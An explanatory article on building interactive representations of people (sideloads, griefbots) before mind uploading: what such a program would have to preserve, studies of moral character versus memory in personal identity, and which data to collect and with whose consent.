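# Interactive representations of a person before mind uploading: the data they need and how to test them

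## What an interactive representation is, and what it would have to preserve

An interactive representation of a person is a computer program that converses or makes decisions as that person would. People build them to let grandchildren question a relative who has died, to answer readers on behalf of a busy author, to let social scientists try out a survey on simulated respondents, and sometimes in the hope of a kind of immortality. Their names vary with the purpose and include digital twin, clone, griefbot and sideload. The target person is the person the program should resemble.

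An interactive representation is something between an archive, which stores what a person said or wrote, and a mind upload, which would copy a person's mind by scanning the structure of their brain and running it on a computer. Nobody can yet upload a human mind.

Suppose a woman dies, and her son wonders whether to sell her house to a developer who has just made an offer. If he searches an archive of her records, he may find a letter from 1998 in which she turned down an earlier buyer. She wrote the letter herself, but he has to work out what it implies about the new offer. If he puts the question to an interactive representation, it replies about this developer and this price, in something like her voice. She never gave that reply. The program inferred it from her records, and the inference may be perceptive, mistaken or entirely made up. An upload would simulate her neurons taking in the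 question instead of working from records, and if the scan had captured enough, the answer would be the one her brain would have produced.

Nearly all current representations run on a large language model, a program trained on an enormous body of text to predict what text comes next. It writes replies by making this prediction repeatedly. The model starts with no information about the baker, so the builder collects a mindfile of her letters, diaries, chat logs and perhaps interview transcripts. The simplest method is to include the whole mindfile in the model's input for every conversation, but it has to fit into the context window, the amount of text the model can take into account at once. With retrieval, software searches the mindfile for passages relevant to the current question and adds only those to the input. In fine-tuning, the builder trains the model further on her own words or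 answers, which changes its weights, the internal numbers that determine its predictions. With any of these methods, the model can still draw on things the baker never learned, such as contract law and Portuguese, and the representation has to avoid using them.

### Sideloading, uploading and reconstruction

The word "sideloading" comes from Greg Egan's novel *Zendegi* (2010), in which a dying journalist, Martin, wants a virtual version of himself to help raise his young son. A computer scientist builds one by scanning Martin's brain while prompting him with images and memories. A review of the novel in Strange Horizons uses "side-loading" for this scanning process. Martin then tests the copy by entering virtual reality disguised as his son, and it overreacts to his behaviour badly enough to upset him.

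*Sideloading* (Turchin and Sitelew, 2024) keeps the term "sideloading" and the testing but no longer uses a scanner. It defines sideloading as making a digital model of a living person, currently with a language model and a very long set of written instructions and facts, and improving it over repeated rounds of that person's feedback. Turchin and Sitelew contrast this with uploading, which requires a physical connection to the brain (implants, nanorobots or tomography) to read how its neurons are connected and how strong each connection is. They report that uploading had progressed as far as nematode worms and flies. The person plays no active part in uploading, which could take place after death.

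Turchin had earlier described another route, reconstruction from traces, in which a future superintelligence gathers all the remaining information about a person and computes what sort of mind would have left it. A person can help now by saving as much data as possible, especially the most predictive data, but the reconstruction can't happen until that superintelligence exists.

Sideloading requires a living person who is willing to work on the model, but it doesn't need a scanner or a superintelligence. Turchin and Sitelew expect most of the quality to come from that person checking and correcting the model, which neither of the other routes assumes. The most common use of the technology, a bot built from a dead person's messages, is therefore not strictly a sideload, since the person cannot correct it. It is closer to a modest reconstruction from traces with present-day tools. Turchin and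 Sitelew also hold that, in theory, all the routes converge on models that behave alike. Turchin's sideload of himself was some way short of that convergence, getting 70 percent of facts and 20 percent of his style right by his own estimate.

People were making interactive representations before good tools existed. For decades the only method was the hand-scripted chatbot, in which a programmer wrote the rules that turned a user's sentence into a reply. The best known is ELIZA, from the 1960s. Turchin and Sitelew's list of 25 projects starts in 2010 with Martine Rothblatt's Bina48, which also exists as a physical robot. In 2016 came Ray Kurzweil's model of Fred Kurzweil and Eugenia Kuyda's bot of Roman Mazurenko, and in 2017 James Vlahos's bot of his father John. Large language models then made the work much easier. In 2022 Eric Schwitzgebel and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 to answer as the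 philosopher Daniel Dennett, and in 2023 Michelle Huang made a chatbot of her younger self. Of the 19 closed-source projects on the list, Turchin and Sitelew could confirm in September 2024 that four were still online and open to the public. They counted twelve as already lost or likely to disappear when their creators die. The Mazurenko bot, which was central to the first versions of the companion app Replika, is among those already lost.

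### Six components

This leaves open what a builder should try to preserve. *Identity from the Outside* (Brunet, 2026) starts with the obvious components, a language model, a personality and some memories, and ends with six. They are easier to see in a particular person, so here they are for the baker.

| Component | What it covers | In the baker's case |
|---|---|---|
| Generating machinery | Whatever produces speech and action: language, voice, perception, body | Her accent, and the way she kneads the air while she talks |
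| Dispositions | Values, traits, manner of expression | She is blunt about money and never lets a guest pay |
| Memory | Biography, culture, practical knowledge | The winter the roof gave way; how much salt goes into rye bread |
| Way of changing | How experience alters the person | One bad loan made her cautious for twenty years, but she forgets a quarrel by supper |
| Context | Place, moment, company | She is franker about the house when her sister is out of the room |
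| Consequences | Events that lastingly alter what she has, wants or owes | She promised a neighbour first refusal, and keeping her word would cost her money |

The last row is the least familiar. Brunet argues that chance alone does not make a biography, so feeding random events to a chatbot does not give it one. An event counts in this row only to the extent that it durably changes the system's own resources, goals or commitments in a way the system cannot undo.

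Brunet also writes the scheme as a process in time. In slightly simpler notation than his, let $s_t$ stand for a person's inner state at time $t$, which starts out as their dispositions, their memories and a register of resources, goals and commitments. Let $c_t$ be the context, $e_t$ an event with consequences, and $b_t$ what the person says or does. Then

$$b_t \sim G(s_t, c_t), \qquad s_{t+1} \sim H(s_t, c_t, e_t)$$

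In the left-hand formula, which covers behaviour, the generating machinery $G$ sets the probabilities of responses, given the present state and the situation. In the right-hand formula, which covers how the person changes, $H$ sets the probabilities of the next state, given the present one and what has just happened. A chatbot that reads the same mindfile at the start of each conversation and saves nothing afterwards implements only the left-hand formula, because its state $s$ returns to the starting value every time.

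That is roughly where Brunet draws the line between what is easy to copy and what is not. A builder can copy a state, but a life in progress is harder to copy, because from the moment of copying there are two lives with different events.

Brunet calls the scheme a first heuristic and points out that its components overlap. The way someone learns belongs to dispositions as much as to change, and an event becomes memory once the person has absorbed it. Nobody has yet measured how much each component contributes. Brunet conjectures that the answer depends on who is talking to the representation and for how long. Machinery and dispositions should be enough for a short chat with a stranger. Memory and context start to matter over longer exchanges, and a spouse would notice the missing change and consequences over many months. The conjecture is plausible but has no direct evidence, because to Brunet's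 knowledge no published study has had judges interact with a candidate copy over weeks or months.

### Three questions about a copy

The word "identity" also covers three questions that need different tests. Brunet asks separately whether the system is like this particular person, whether it is like a human being, and whether it is an individual at all.

Turing tests, in which judges hold short text conversations and try to pick out the machine, measure only whether a program seems human. Brunet cites a three-party version by Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen in which judges took GPT-4.5 for the human more than 70 percent of the time when it was instructed to play a fictional persona. It failed without those instructions. Passing such a test is no evidence that a program resembles the baker, because an invented character can pass too. Testing for resemblance requires her own answers for comparison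 or, better, a judge who knew her.

Judging individuality doesn't require comparing the system with anyone. Brunet asks whether the system has stakes of its own, meaning that it bears the consequences of what it does and can lose something and stay worse off. When a chatbot makes a rash promise, the company that runs it can reset it and leave it no worse off, whereas nobody could reset the baker.

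A system can do well on any one of these questions and badly on the others. A chatbot can pass for human without resembling any particular person, and a model can match someone's questionnaire answers without being an individual in Brunet's sense. Headlines that call a system "indistinguishable from a person" are nearly always based on a test of human-likeness.

### Moral character against memory

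Of the six components, a mindfile can most directly supply dispositions and memory. Ordinary people did not choose memory when researchers asked which matters more. A long tradition going back to John Locke does tie personal identity to memory, and anyone who starts a mindfile will probably begin by writing down memories.

*The essential moral self* (Strohminger and Nichols, 2014) reports five experiments on imagined cases. In one, 148 Americans read about Jim, who has a partial brain transplant after an accident, and rated on a seven-point scale how strongly they disagreed that the patient was still Jim. Ratings averaged 2.3 among readers told that Jim had no mental change, 2.7 among those told he could no longer recognise objects, 3.7 among those told he had lost his autobiographical memories, and 4.8 among those told he had lost his moral conscience. Another 209 people imagined pills that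 each remove one trait, and judged how much the taker would change, from 0 to 100 percent. The estimated change averaged 61 percent for moral traits, 52 percent for personality traits and 39 percent for memories.

In the remaining experiments, participants considered a soul that moves into a new body, a reincarnated person, and an old friend after forty years apart, and moral traits ranked highest each time. In the reincarnation study, participants judged each of ten moral traits more likely to survive than any of ten other character traits, including intelligence and humour. The result seems solid within its scope, since FORRT's atlas of replications lists Feldman and Wong's 2025 replication of *The essential moral self* as successful.

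The averages combine kinds of memory that people rated very differently. In the pill experiment, people barely minded losing memories of commuting to work (22 percent) or of how to ride a bike (20 percent), but they put cherished memories of time with parents at 53 percent and traumatic memories at 66 percent, higher than several of the moral traits. Losing the ability to recognise celebrities scored 19 percent, compared with 69 percent for loved ones. So memory does matter to these judges when it concerns other people, and they would presumably consider a representation of the baker poor if it remembered her recipes but not her son.

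In *Neurodegeneration and Identity*, Strohminger and Nichols (2015) studied real illness rather than imagined pills. They surveyed 248 relatives and friends of patients with Alzheimer's disease, frontotemporal dementia (which often damages moral behaviour) or amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (which mainly affects movement). About three quarters of the respondents described a spouse or partner. They reported symptoms, rated how far the patient had changed on a range of traits, and answered questions such as whether the patient ever seemed like a stranger. On a five-point scale for "still the same person underneath", patients with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis averaged 4.2, those with Alzheimer's 3.4 and those with frontotemporal dementia 3.0, although the three groups were about equally impaired in daily life.

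The researchers then compared these changes in one statistical model. Change in moral traits was by far the strongest predictor of perceived identity change, with a standardised coefficient of 0.73. This means that one standard deviation more moral change went with 0.73 standard deviations more perceived identity change, other things equal. Loss of language had a small effect (0.15), while amnesia, depression and change in non-moral personality traits had no detectable effect. A limitation is that the same relative supplied both ratings in one sitting, so someone who already felt estranged may have rated the patient's character more harshly as well. But a study that used different questionnaires, *Are spousal carers’ perceptions of continuity and discontinuity within the relationship influenced by the symptoms of dementia?*, also found no correlation between the patient's memory problems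 and the carer's sense that the relationship had continued.

The studies do not yet show that a representation with the right values can have a patchy memory and still be accepted as the person. Every participant was judging a change in someone whose identity was never in doubt. The husband with dementia still had his face and his voice, and his wife knew from his diagnosis why he had forgotten their wedding. People would doubt a copy from the start. The studies also dealt with lost memories, whereas language models confabulate, presenting invented memories as real. A program that fondly describes a wedding that never took place reveals that it is not the person, which forgetting a real wedding does not. Brunet therefore treats the findings as a hypothesis that those close to a person may notice drifting values before they notice gaps in memory, and proposes an experiment to test it against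 the alternative that they first notice the absence of wear, grudges and growth.

Researchers also dispute what the participants meant by "the same person". *The moral self and moral duties* (Everett, Skorburg and Savulescu, 2020) describes Christina Starmans and Paul Bloom's criticism that being alike is different from being one and the same person. Identical twins may be alike in every respect and still be two people, and someone who says that Jim is "not the same person" after his accident probably does not think that his debts have lapsed. Lithuanian has separate phrases for the two senses, and when Renatas Berniūnas and Vilius Dranseika used them, participants became more willing to say that a man who had lost his memories was still the same person.

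Everett and colleagues answered with an experiment on duties, in which 290 people imagined that a mad scientist had swapped the brain of someone close to them with a stranger's. In one version nothing else changed, in another both patients lost their memories, and in a third both lost their consciences. When nothing else had changed, 18 percent said neither patient was their loved one, compared with 32 percent after the loss of memory and 40 percent after the loss of conscience. Participants then learned that there was medicine for only one patient. More of them chose to save neither when conscience was gone than in the other two versions, which the researchers take as a sign that people were tracking something like identity, and not just likeness. They may be right, but a patient who no longer cares about anyone's suffering might also seem dangerous or less deserving, and a participant could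 refuse to save him for that reason without doubting who he was.

### Behaviour, consciousness and survival

The passport problem is far more pressing for a copy than for Jim. How well a representation behaves does not settle whether it has any experience, or whether the target person in any sense lives on in it.

Brunet sets these questions aside because nobody has solved the hard problem of consciousness, the question of why physical processes give rise to experience at all, and because outsiders only know of someone's consciousness through what that person says and does. He asks only whether judges can tell the copy from the original. A judge sees both and has to say which is which. Brunet defines the judge's advantage as $|2 \times \text{accuracy} - 1|$, and indiscernibility as one minus that advantage. A judge who is right half the time is guessing, so the advantage is 0 and indiscernibility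 is 1. At 75 percent accuracy, both are 0.5. A judge who is wrong every time also has an advantage of 1, because being wrong that reliably requires telling the two apart. The score depends on the system, the judge and the test conditions, so the same program may be indiscernible from the baker to a customer and obviously fake to the baker's son.

Brunet uses this as a working method and makes no claim about what identity ultimately is. Some would go further and say that only behaviour matters. This view is appealing because the son never had access to his mother's experience while she was alive. He had her advice, her jokes and the way she forgave him, and he loved her because of those. If a program supplies all of them, it is hard to say what is missing.

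One answer starts from the fact that sideloading happens during life. If the baker finished a perfect sideload, she would be in her kitchen and the program would be on a server. If she then learned that she would die on Friday, the program's existence would not seem like a reason for her to stop minding. As with the twins, the program is exactly like her but is not her. The builder could also start it on ten machines at once, and ten separate programs can hardly each be the one woman in the kitchen.

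Defenders of the behavioural view can reply with the philosopher Derek Parfit's 1971 argument that psychological continuity, not strict identity, is what matters in survival. Such continuity comes in degrees and could in principle hold between one person and several successors, so on that view the ten copies are not a problem. But the view requires a great deal of continuity, in memory and intention as well as manner, and a program that has learned to talk like someone from a few hundred pages preserves very little of it.

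The argument from other minds is also weaker for a program than for a person. When people infer experience from one another's behaviour, they know that they have similar brains and upbringings. A language model has learned from human writing to produce the sentences people write when they feel something, so those sentences alone are poor evidence of feeling. The model may still have experience, but a longer or better conversation would not settle whether it does.

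Turchin hopes to achieve immortality through sideloading but does not claim to have done so. He and Sitelew presume that a sideload lacks consciousness, and on the project's page Turchin concedes that "it is not me" in the ontological sense. He expects someone to solve that problem separately, for instance by merging the sideload with his revived but amnesiac brain after cryopreservation. In Egan's novel, the worry is instead that an incomplete copy could be a person. The scientist is unsure what Martin's copy is turning into, and she eventually decides that it is wrong to force an "abridged, mutilated person" into existence just because the technology can do no better.

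Brunet raises a problem that exists even if neither question has been answered. A faithful copy of a dead person is, by design, hard to disbelieve. He doubts this is always good for mourners, and he thinks the choice should not be left to default settings.

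## Choosing and collecting the data

The underlying model fills gaps in the baker's mindfile with whatever is typical of people like her. The most useful records are therefore those that show how she differs from other bakers her age, and the builder has to find them in the hours she is willing to give.

### Ranking facts by what they predict

Turchin and Sitelew suggest ranking every fact about a person by how well it predicts what that person will say or do. Age, birthplace, nationality, gender and mother tongue rank high. The name of Turchin's literature teacher ranks low because he thinks of her only when someone asks, and the phone numbers he has forgotten predict nothing. Turchin recommends starting with at least 100 facts, most important first, and preferably reaching 500.

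They then sort the material into three groups. Core facts, such as that the baker never lets a guest pay, shape everyday behaviour, so they belong in the model's input for every conversation. Long-term memories, such as the winter the roof gave way, are those she recalls when prompted, and can be retrieved when relevant. Historical facts, such as the price of flour on a 1987 invoice, are true but she no longer remembers them. Turchin and Sitelew would use these only to find new facts that matter.

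A missing core fact does more harm than a missing memory, because it spoils many answers, while a missing memory looks like ordinary forgetting. A trivial memory sorted into the core list by mistake will keep coming up in conversation.

Turchin ranked his facts by judgement, and nobody has measured whether the ranking is right. There is some reason to doubt that demographic facts belong so near the top. His own sideload was more aggressive and vulgar than he is and invented memories to match, which he blames on the model's stereotypes about his age and nationality. In *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (2026), leaving demographic and personality data out of the model's instructions made no consistent difference to how well it simulated people changing their minds, though every version still included each person's starting opinion and familiarity with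 the topic. The baker's existing view of property developers is therefore probably more useful to collect than her date of birth.

Turchin also asked a model to read his list and predict a fact that was not yet on it. The guesses were plausible but generic. The same method could save the baker time, since she could skip the facts the model guesses correctly and record only those it gets wrong.

### One person's archive in numbers

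*Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026) describes one such collection in unusual detail. The team, at the University of Illinois, wanted a program that could pass for their lead author in text chats with his friends. He was 29, ethnically Indonesian, and had lived in the United States for 12 years. They chose him because few people outside the team would share this much personal data.

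He gathered 434,085 messages from 4,637 conversations with 2,949 people, dating from 2013 to 2024. He wrote 38.9 percent of the messages, or about 169,000.

| Platform | Share of messages | Share of conversations | How he got them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook Messenger | 64.5% | 30.6% | Meta's "Download Your Information" page |
| Apple iMessage | 17.8% | 28.3% | A tool that reads the message database on his Mac |
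| Instagram | 11.2% | 13.1% | Meta's "Download Your Information" page |
| WhatsApp | 5.2% | 0.5% | The app's own export function |
| Tinder | 1.2% | 26.6% | A request through his account settings |
| Hinge | 0.1% | 1.1% | A request through his account settings |

The two dating apps released only his side of each conversation. Privacy law helped him get most of the other data, since rules such as the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) require platforms to let people download their own data.

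He then put timestamps, sender names and text into one format, and removed links, pictures, automatic notifications and sensitive content. Some people had written to him from several accounts, which he matched by hand. He de-identified the archive by replacing each sender's name with a code and deleting the key that linked codes to names. The raw messages never left his device. He sent only the de-identified version to the commercial services that ran the model and searched the messages, and he destroyed that version when the study ended.

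The other three files were quick to make. He spent about 20 minutes on a 120-item personality test, which scores five broad traits and 30 narrower ones. The team turned the scores into short descriptions and wrote a profile of his writing style, covering his vocabulary, sentence structure, spelling and emoji use. He also spent an hour writing a 2,400-word autobiography about his background, education, friendships, beliefs and preferences.

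Collecting the messages was slow because it took separate requests to each company and custom scripts to merge the results. Sorting them was also hard on him because he had to reread exchanges with former partners and with close friends who had since died. A family doing this for the baker should expect the same difficulties.

Wellyanto and colleagues acknowledge that de-identifying also has a drawback, since a system that has lost the names of a man's friends can recall less about them. Removing the target person's own distinctive details would do far more harm. Arefin and Hammad (2026), in *Privacy-Personalization Trade-offs in LLMs*, had Claude Sonnet 4 rewrite tweets in the style of 250 Twitter users, and judges compared each result with what the user had really written. When the model had a user's original tweets to imitate, judges chose its version 49.7 percent of the time, about as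 often as the real one. When the slang, personal details and cultural references in those tweets were neutralised, the tweets kept 94.8 percent of their meaning, but judges chose the model's version only 13.0 percent of the time. Two other language models did most of the judging, though a small panel of people showed the same pattern. The builder should therefore mask other people's details but keep the baker's own wording.

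### What each kind of data supplies

Messages are the best source of how someone talks, but they contain few basic facts about the person's life, because friends already know them. Wellyanto and colleagues found that their lead author's core biography rarely appeared in his chats, and that the autobiography and style profile seemed to fill the gap. For example, the model treated "ok2", a piece of Indonesian slang, as a typing error until the style profile explained it.

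Messages also vary with the recipient. An early version of the Illinois system used only WhatsApp, where the lead author talked to his family, and it was polite and reserved. Another used only Tinder and was aggressively flirty. The final version pooled all six platforms, which avoids both extremes but blurs real differences between how he treats his mother and how he treats a date. Labeling each conversation with the relationship keeps that information. These are the team's impressions from building the system, since they never tested it with one kind of data removed at a time.

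Diaries cover what people don't tell their friends. Turchin's long-term memory file consists mostly of his diaries from the past 15 years. He also writes down his stream of thought without editing it, as a sample of his private thinking. Essays and other published work show how a person argues in public. A model may already have learned that public version of a well-known author, and Turchin and Sitelew warn that a builder may have to override it. People are unreliable about themselves in private too, so Turchin and Sitelew instruct the model to treat the facts file sceptically.

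Unlike existing records, interviews let an interviewer follow up on a vague answer. They also work for people like the baker, who may never have kept a diary. Wellyanto and colleagues mention that Joon Sung Park and colleagues built models of people from two-hour interview transcripts.

The wording of the questions makes some difference. *AVI-Personality* (Zhang, Shang and colleagues, 2026) recorded 646 Americans answering six interview questions for a fictitious job. Two were general, such as "How would your best friend describe you?" The other four asked people to think of past situations, such as a time someone had annoyed them, and to say how they usually behave and why. Trained psychologists who watched the recordings agreed more closely in their personality ratings after the questions about situations than after the general ones. For honesty and humility, agreement rose from 0.53 to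 0.65, where 1 is perfect agreement. For most traits, their ratings also came somewhat closer to people's ratings of themselves. The answers lasted only a minute or two and came from people trying to look employable, so an hour-long interview at home, with no job at stake, should bring out more.

Questionnaires are quick and easy to compare, but they seem to add little to a representation. Wellyanto and colleagues thought the personality scores were the least useful of their four files, helping mainly to offset the model's habitual politeness. They also cite work by Tianyi Peng and colleagues, who built models from more than 500 survey answers per person and found that the models' answers to new questions correlated only weakly (0.20) with the person's own. The baker's answers may be more useful if the builder keeps them out of the mindfile and uses them to check the finished system.

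Self-ratings also leave out what others notice. In the job-interview study, people's own ratings explained 2.7 to 11.0 percent of the variation in recruiters' judgments of them, while the psychologists' ratings from the situational questions explained 17.7 to 26.6 percent. Part of that gap must come from psychologists and recruiters having watched the same videos, but the gap is still a reason to interview the baker's sister as well as the baker.

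Builders neglect records of actual decisions, with the reasons, more often than any other kind of data. Neither Turchin's files nor the Illinois archive has a separate place for them. Direct evidence of their value is lacking, but the baker's 1998 letter turning down a buyer shows how they could help. The letter doesn't say whether she thought the price too low, disliked the man, or had already promised the house to a neighbour, and each reason implies a different answer to the new developer. A short note made at the time, listing what she could have done and why she didn't, would have recorded the reason. A decision also shows what she did when she had to give something up, which an opinion in a questionnaire does not.

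### How much text is enough

Turchin and Sitelew estimate that the lifetime memories a person can put into words would fit in about 10,000 pages. They start from a published estimate that conscious memory amounts to between 1 and 2.5 gigabytes, including images and skills. Turchin guesses that around 100 megabytes of this could be text, most of it junk. He estimates the size of the worthwhile part from famous memoirs. Casanova's run to 3,700 pages, Herzen's to 2,700 and Saint-Simon's to 8,000. Since none of these men wrote down everything, he rounds up to 10,000 pages, or about 10 megabytes.

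By that measure, his own sideload, built on roughly 1,000 pages, contains a tenth of his memory. He thinks it contains about 70 percent of the important part, because he knew which questions people would ask and wrote those answers first.

The estimate may be off by a factor of several, because it rests on three exceptional writers, and Saint-Simon's pages are largely about other people at the court of Louis XIV. It is still useful for planning. The page counts that Turchin and Sitelew give for well-known authors work out at about 220 words a page, so 10,000 pages would be about 2.2 million words. At the Illinois author's pace of 2,400 words an hour, the baker would be writing for more than 900 hours, or about 23 full working weeks. Few people will do that, so the order matters a great deal.

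As a corpus grows, additional text also adds less new information. Turchin and Sitelew compressed the collected works of several authors to estimate how much unrepeated material each contained. Their Lenin corpus has 50 percent more characters than their Strugatsky brothers corpus, but it compressed to almost the same size, 8.8 megabytes compared with 8.5. The comparison is rough because only the Strugatsky text is marked as Russian.

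Private messages show a similar levelling off. Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Individual Turing Test*, used a volunteer's archive of 72,652 messages, about a sixth the size of the Illinois one. They gave their system the most recent year of messages, then the most recent two, and so on up to ten. The overlap in wording between its replies and the volunteer's real ones grew until about eight years, then levelled off and declined slightly. Guo and colleagues suspect that the oldest messages introduce outdated habits. But this measure favours replies that sound like the volunteer does now, and old messages may still matter to a representation that has to answer questions about the past.

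Social media posts gave a more discouraging result. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues, 2026) studied 125 Facebook users who had completed a personality questionnaire and shared their posts. Four models read each user's posts and filled in a 60-item questionnaire as that user. The researchers turned the answers into trait scores from 1 to 5 and compared them with the users' own scores. They also had the models answer without reading any posts, to see what the posts contributed.

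The posts helped surprisingly little. When GPT-4 answered one item at a time, its average error for openness to experience fell from 0.58 without the posts to 0.50 with them. The error of Gemma, a smaller model, rose slightly, from 0.47 to 0.49. Gains were larger in some other cases, but there was no consistent pattern.

GPT-4's average error on openness was 0.50, but its error was about 0.2 for the most open quarter of users and about 1.1 for the least open quarter. Most of these users were very open, so a model that predicts high openness for everyone will usually be nearly right, but badly wrong about someone who hates novelty. This is a serious fault in a representation of a person, because extreme traits are much of what makes people recognisable.

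The researchers gave GPT-4 increasingly large portions of the posts from the six users who had written the most. More text sometimes reduced the error, sometimes increased it and sometimes had no effect. On the longest text, the other models' results varied more than GPT-4's, and Gemma gave invalid answers beyond roughly 3,500 words.

It is uncertain how far this result applies to a present-day mindfile. The models were GPT-4, Gemma 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, all well behind the best systems of late 2026, and Di Cursi and colleagues say that newer ones may do better. The average user had written only 867 words, about a third of the length of the Illinois author's autobiography, and had written them as status updates for an audience. Turchin and Sitelew think such posts mostly show a curated public image. The study is good evidence against collecting more status updates, but it is hardly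 relevant to diaries or interviews.

Even when the researchers gave the models each user's true trait scores, only GPT-4 used them to produce convincingly consistent answers, and it did so best for extraversion and neuroticism.

### Writing things down or recording everything

The baker could wear a camera instead of choosing what to record. Turchin and Sitelew argue against relying on this, because most of the events that matter happened long before the recording began, or happen in the mind or in private. Someone who writes things down also selects and explains them, while a recording leaves that work for later. In 2024 transcription was still poor, especially for Russian, and it only produced more text. They still think it is wise to record the audio of conversations, because later tools will make better use of it.

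Some enthusiasts instead want continuous first-person video on a huge scale. One plan is for 1,000 volunteers to film all their waking hours for five years, which at 14 hours a day would yield nearly 3,000 years of footage for less than $2 million. A model trained on it would learn to predict what a given person does next from everything recorded so far. Supporters argue that a finished text omits much of the thinking that produced it, whereas video shows behaviour as it unfolds, so a model has fewer ways to produce the same behaviour by an inhuman process. They concede that video doesn't capture inner thoughts.

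The two sides are partly addressing different situations. The video plan needs a large group of people to train a new kind of model, while Turchin is advising one person with an ordinary model and a few months. His advice is more practical for the baker, but people can write down only what they notice about themselves. If she judges the salt by how it feels in her palm, she may not be able to say how much she uses, though a few minutes of film would show it.

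The job-interview study directly compared text, voice and video. Zhang and colleagues tested many existing methods for estimating four personality traits from the recordings, and scored each by its average squared error against the psychologists' ratings, so lower is better. The best method that used only the words scored 0.125, and the best that combined words with sound or picture scored 0.123, a trivial gain. The best video-only method scored 0.161, and the best voice-only method scored 0.190.

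Voice, with an error of 0.190, probably predicted the traits only a little better than giving everyone the average rating. Two quite different video methods had identical errors on all four traits, averaging 0.214, and the most likely explanation is that both had learned to do roughly that. The test should have favoured sound and picture, because the psychologists whose ratings it used had watched and heard the candidates, but words still gave the lowest error.

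Video may help more when software first describes it in words. *EMMR* (2026) gave a model the interview transcript and written descriptions of the emotions visible on the speaker's face. On one set of recordings, the error fell from 0.699 to 0.239, and visual cues complemented the transcript better than sound did. The researchers suspect this is because software reads emotion from sound too unreliably.

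All of this concerns short clips and broad traits, and evidence on long recordings of one person is only starting to appear. According to *To Memories and Beyond* (2026), most earlier work on first-person video covered hours or days and relied on labels from outsiders. Its own test uses several years of a person's visual records, with the owner's notes on what the records meant. *NextMe-800* (2026) studies how to predict a person's behaviour from months of first-person video.

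Voice and video also have a use besides prediction. The baker's son will want to hear his mother, which he can't do with a text file. A recorded interview provides both her voice and a transcript at no extra cost.

### People who can answer and people who can't

A living person can correct the mindfile, and the model can help find gaps in it. Turchin and Sitelew ask the model which facts are missing from the list, and they suggest having an existing sideload draw up questions for the next person. They warn that chatbots can strengthen false memories in people they interview as witnesses, as Chan and colleagues found in 2024. Turchin also worries about picking up his sideload's way of speaking. The baker should therefore write or record her own account before she talks to any version of herself, and the builder should keep that account unaltered.

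The mindfile might contain nothing about the summer of 1975 because the person forgot it, because nothing much happened, or because she preferred not to say. Asking her while she is alive distinguishes these cases. After her death they look the same, and a language model tends to fill the gap with an invention. Even a note such as "she would not talk about 1975" is worth having, because the model can then decline the question as she would.

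Relatives can fill some gaps, but only with their own memories of the person. A son's account of a quarrel should be recorded under his name, alongside his sister's if hers differs. The records may also come mostly from one period of life. A woman who bought a smartphone at 70 leaves thousands of messages from her last decade and hardly any from her thirties, so a bot built on them will talk as she did at 75, perhaps when she was ill, even if her children remember her best at 40.

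### Whose permission

The baker has to give permission first, and it must cover more than the existence of a copy. A full mindfile may contain affairs, debts and passwords. Turchin and Sitelew suggest instructing the model not to discuss delicate subjects, but Wellyanto and colleagues point out that determined users can get around written instructions, so anything that must stay secret should be left out of the file. Turchin also recommends labelling the file as fiction and adding an absurd claim, such as having seen a pink elephant in the sky, so that its owner can deny any of it. This seems a bad idea, because it puts known falsehoods into a file whose value depends on its accuracy.

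Turchin and Sitelew think a model of a dead person is justified if the builder is an immediate relative who has legal rights to the archive and knows that the person did not object, or would at least have agreed. They also think it is justified if the person actively supported ideas like sideloading, or was a public figure who deliberately exposed their life to others' interpretation. Their last case is overwhelming proof that the result would be an absolute good, which they reserve for God.

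Most families will need the condition for relatives, but it's weaker than it sounds. A son who inherits a box of letters controls the paper, but inheriting it doesn't show whether his mother wanted a bot made of her. A grieving person can also easily believe that she would have agreed. The condition doesn't settle what to do when the son wants the bot and his aunt is appalled by it. A signed page from the baker naming who may build, talk to and switch off a representation would prevent most of these disputes.

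A person's message archive also contains messages from other people. Of the 434,085 messages in the Illinois archive, about 265,000 came from the lead author's 2,949 correspondents, none of whom had explicitly agreed to their use. Wellyanto and colleagues worked under an ethics review. Only the lead author saw his correspondents' messages, and the team used them for searching but not for training. A facilitator watched every chat, ready to stop it if the system leaked something private.

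Those protections were for a study that ended. In August 2026 OpenAI released a plugin that lets ChatGPT read, search and send a user's Apple messages. Much of the criticism was on behalf of the other person in each conversation, who isn't notified and can't refuse. Wellyanto and colleagues use Helen Nissenbaum's idea of contextual integrity to describe the problem. It holds that the norms of the setting in which people share information continue to apply to it. A friend who wrote to the lead author in confidence did not thereby agree to be part of a machine. European data protection law exempts what individuals do with their own correspondence at home, but this only places such use outside the law's scope and doesn't grant permission. The exemption probably doesn't extend to research.

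Wellyanto and colleagues want messaging platforms to handle consent, since a platform can notify the other person, honour a refusal for one conversation and withdraw access later. This would not cover old archives, where many correspondents have moved on or died.

However, a builder can shrink the problem considerably by dropping short conversations. Three quarters of the conversations in the Illinois archive had 20 messages or fewer. Dropping these would remove roughly 3,500 conversations but at most 16 percent of the messages. The remaining correspondents are mostly people the target person knows well enough to ask.

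### An order of collection

Nobody has compared different orders of collecting data. The order below is the author's inference from the evidence, for a living person with limited time. It starts with what only that person can supply, such as the reasons for their choices, because messages and photographs will still exist after the person dies.

1. Written permission, naming who may build the representation, who may use it and who may end it, along with the passwords or legal access that her family would need to export her accounts later.
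2. A ranked list of 100 core facts, growing towards 500. It should include what she thinks is right and wrong, and a short description of each person she loves, since people judging whether someone is still the same care most about moral character and about memories of those close to them.
3. Several hours of recorded interviews about particular situations: what happened, what she did and why. The recordings also preserve her voice.
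4. Her 20 or so biggest decisions, with the options she turned down and her reasons, and a short note whenever she makes another.
5. A dated outline of her life, one line for each year, with gaps marked as forgotten, uneventful or private.
6. Messages from her long conversations, labelled by relationship, after asking the people at the other end.
7. Diaries, letters and essays, and new memories for as long as she enjoys writing them.
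8. A few short films of things she does without thinking, such as shaping a loaf. Continuous recording can wait until someone shows that it helps.

The builder can give a personality questionnaire at any point, since it takes only 20 minutes, but should keep the answers out of the mindfile and save them for testing. If the baker is already ill, the interviews should start as soon as she gives permission, and the builder can take the list of facts from the transcripts.

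## Building the representation

The builder now has to connect the ranked list of facts, interview transcripts, letters and labelled messages to a language model. There are four ways to do this: a long prompt, retrieval, fine-tuning, and an agent that keeps its own memory. Most working systems combine at least two.

### Four ways to put a person into a model

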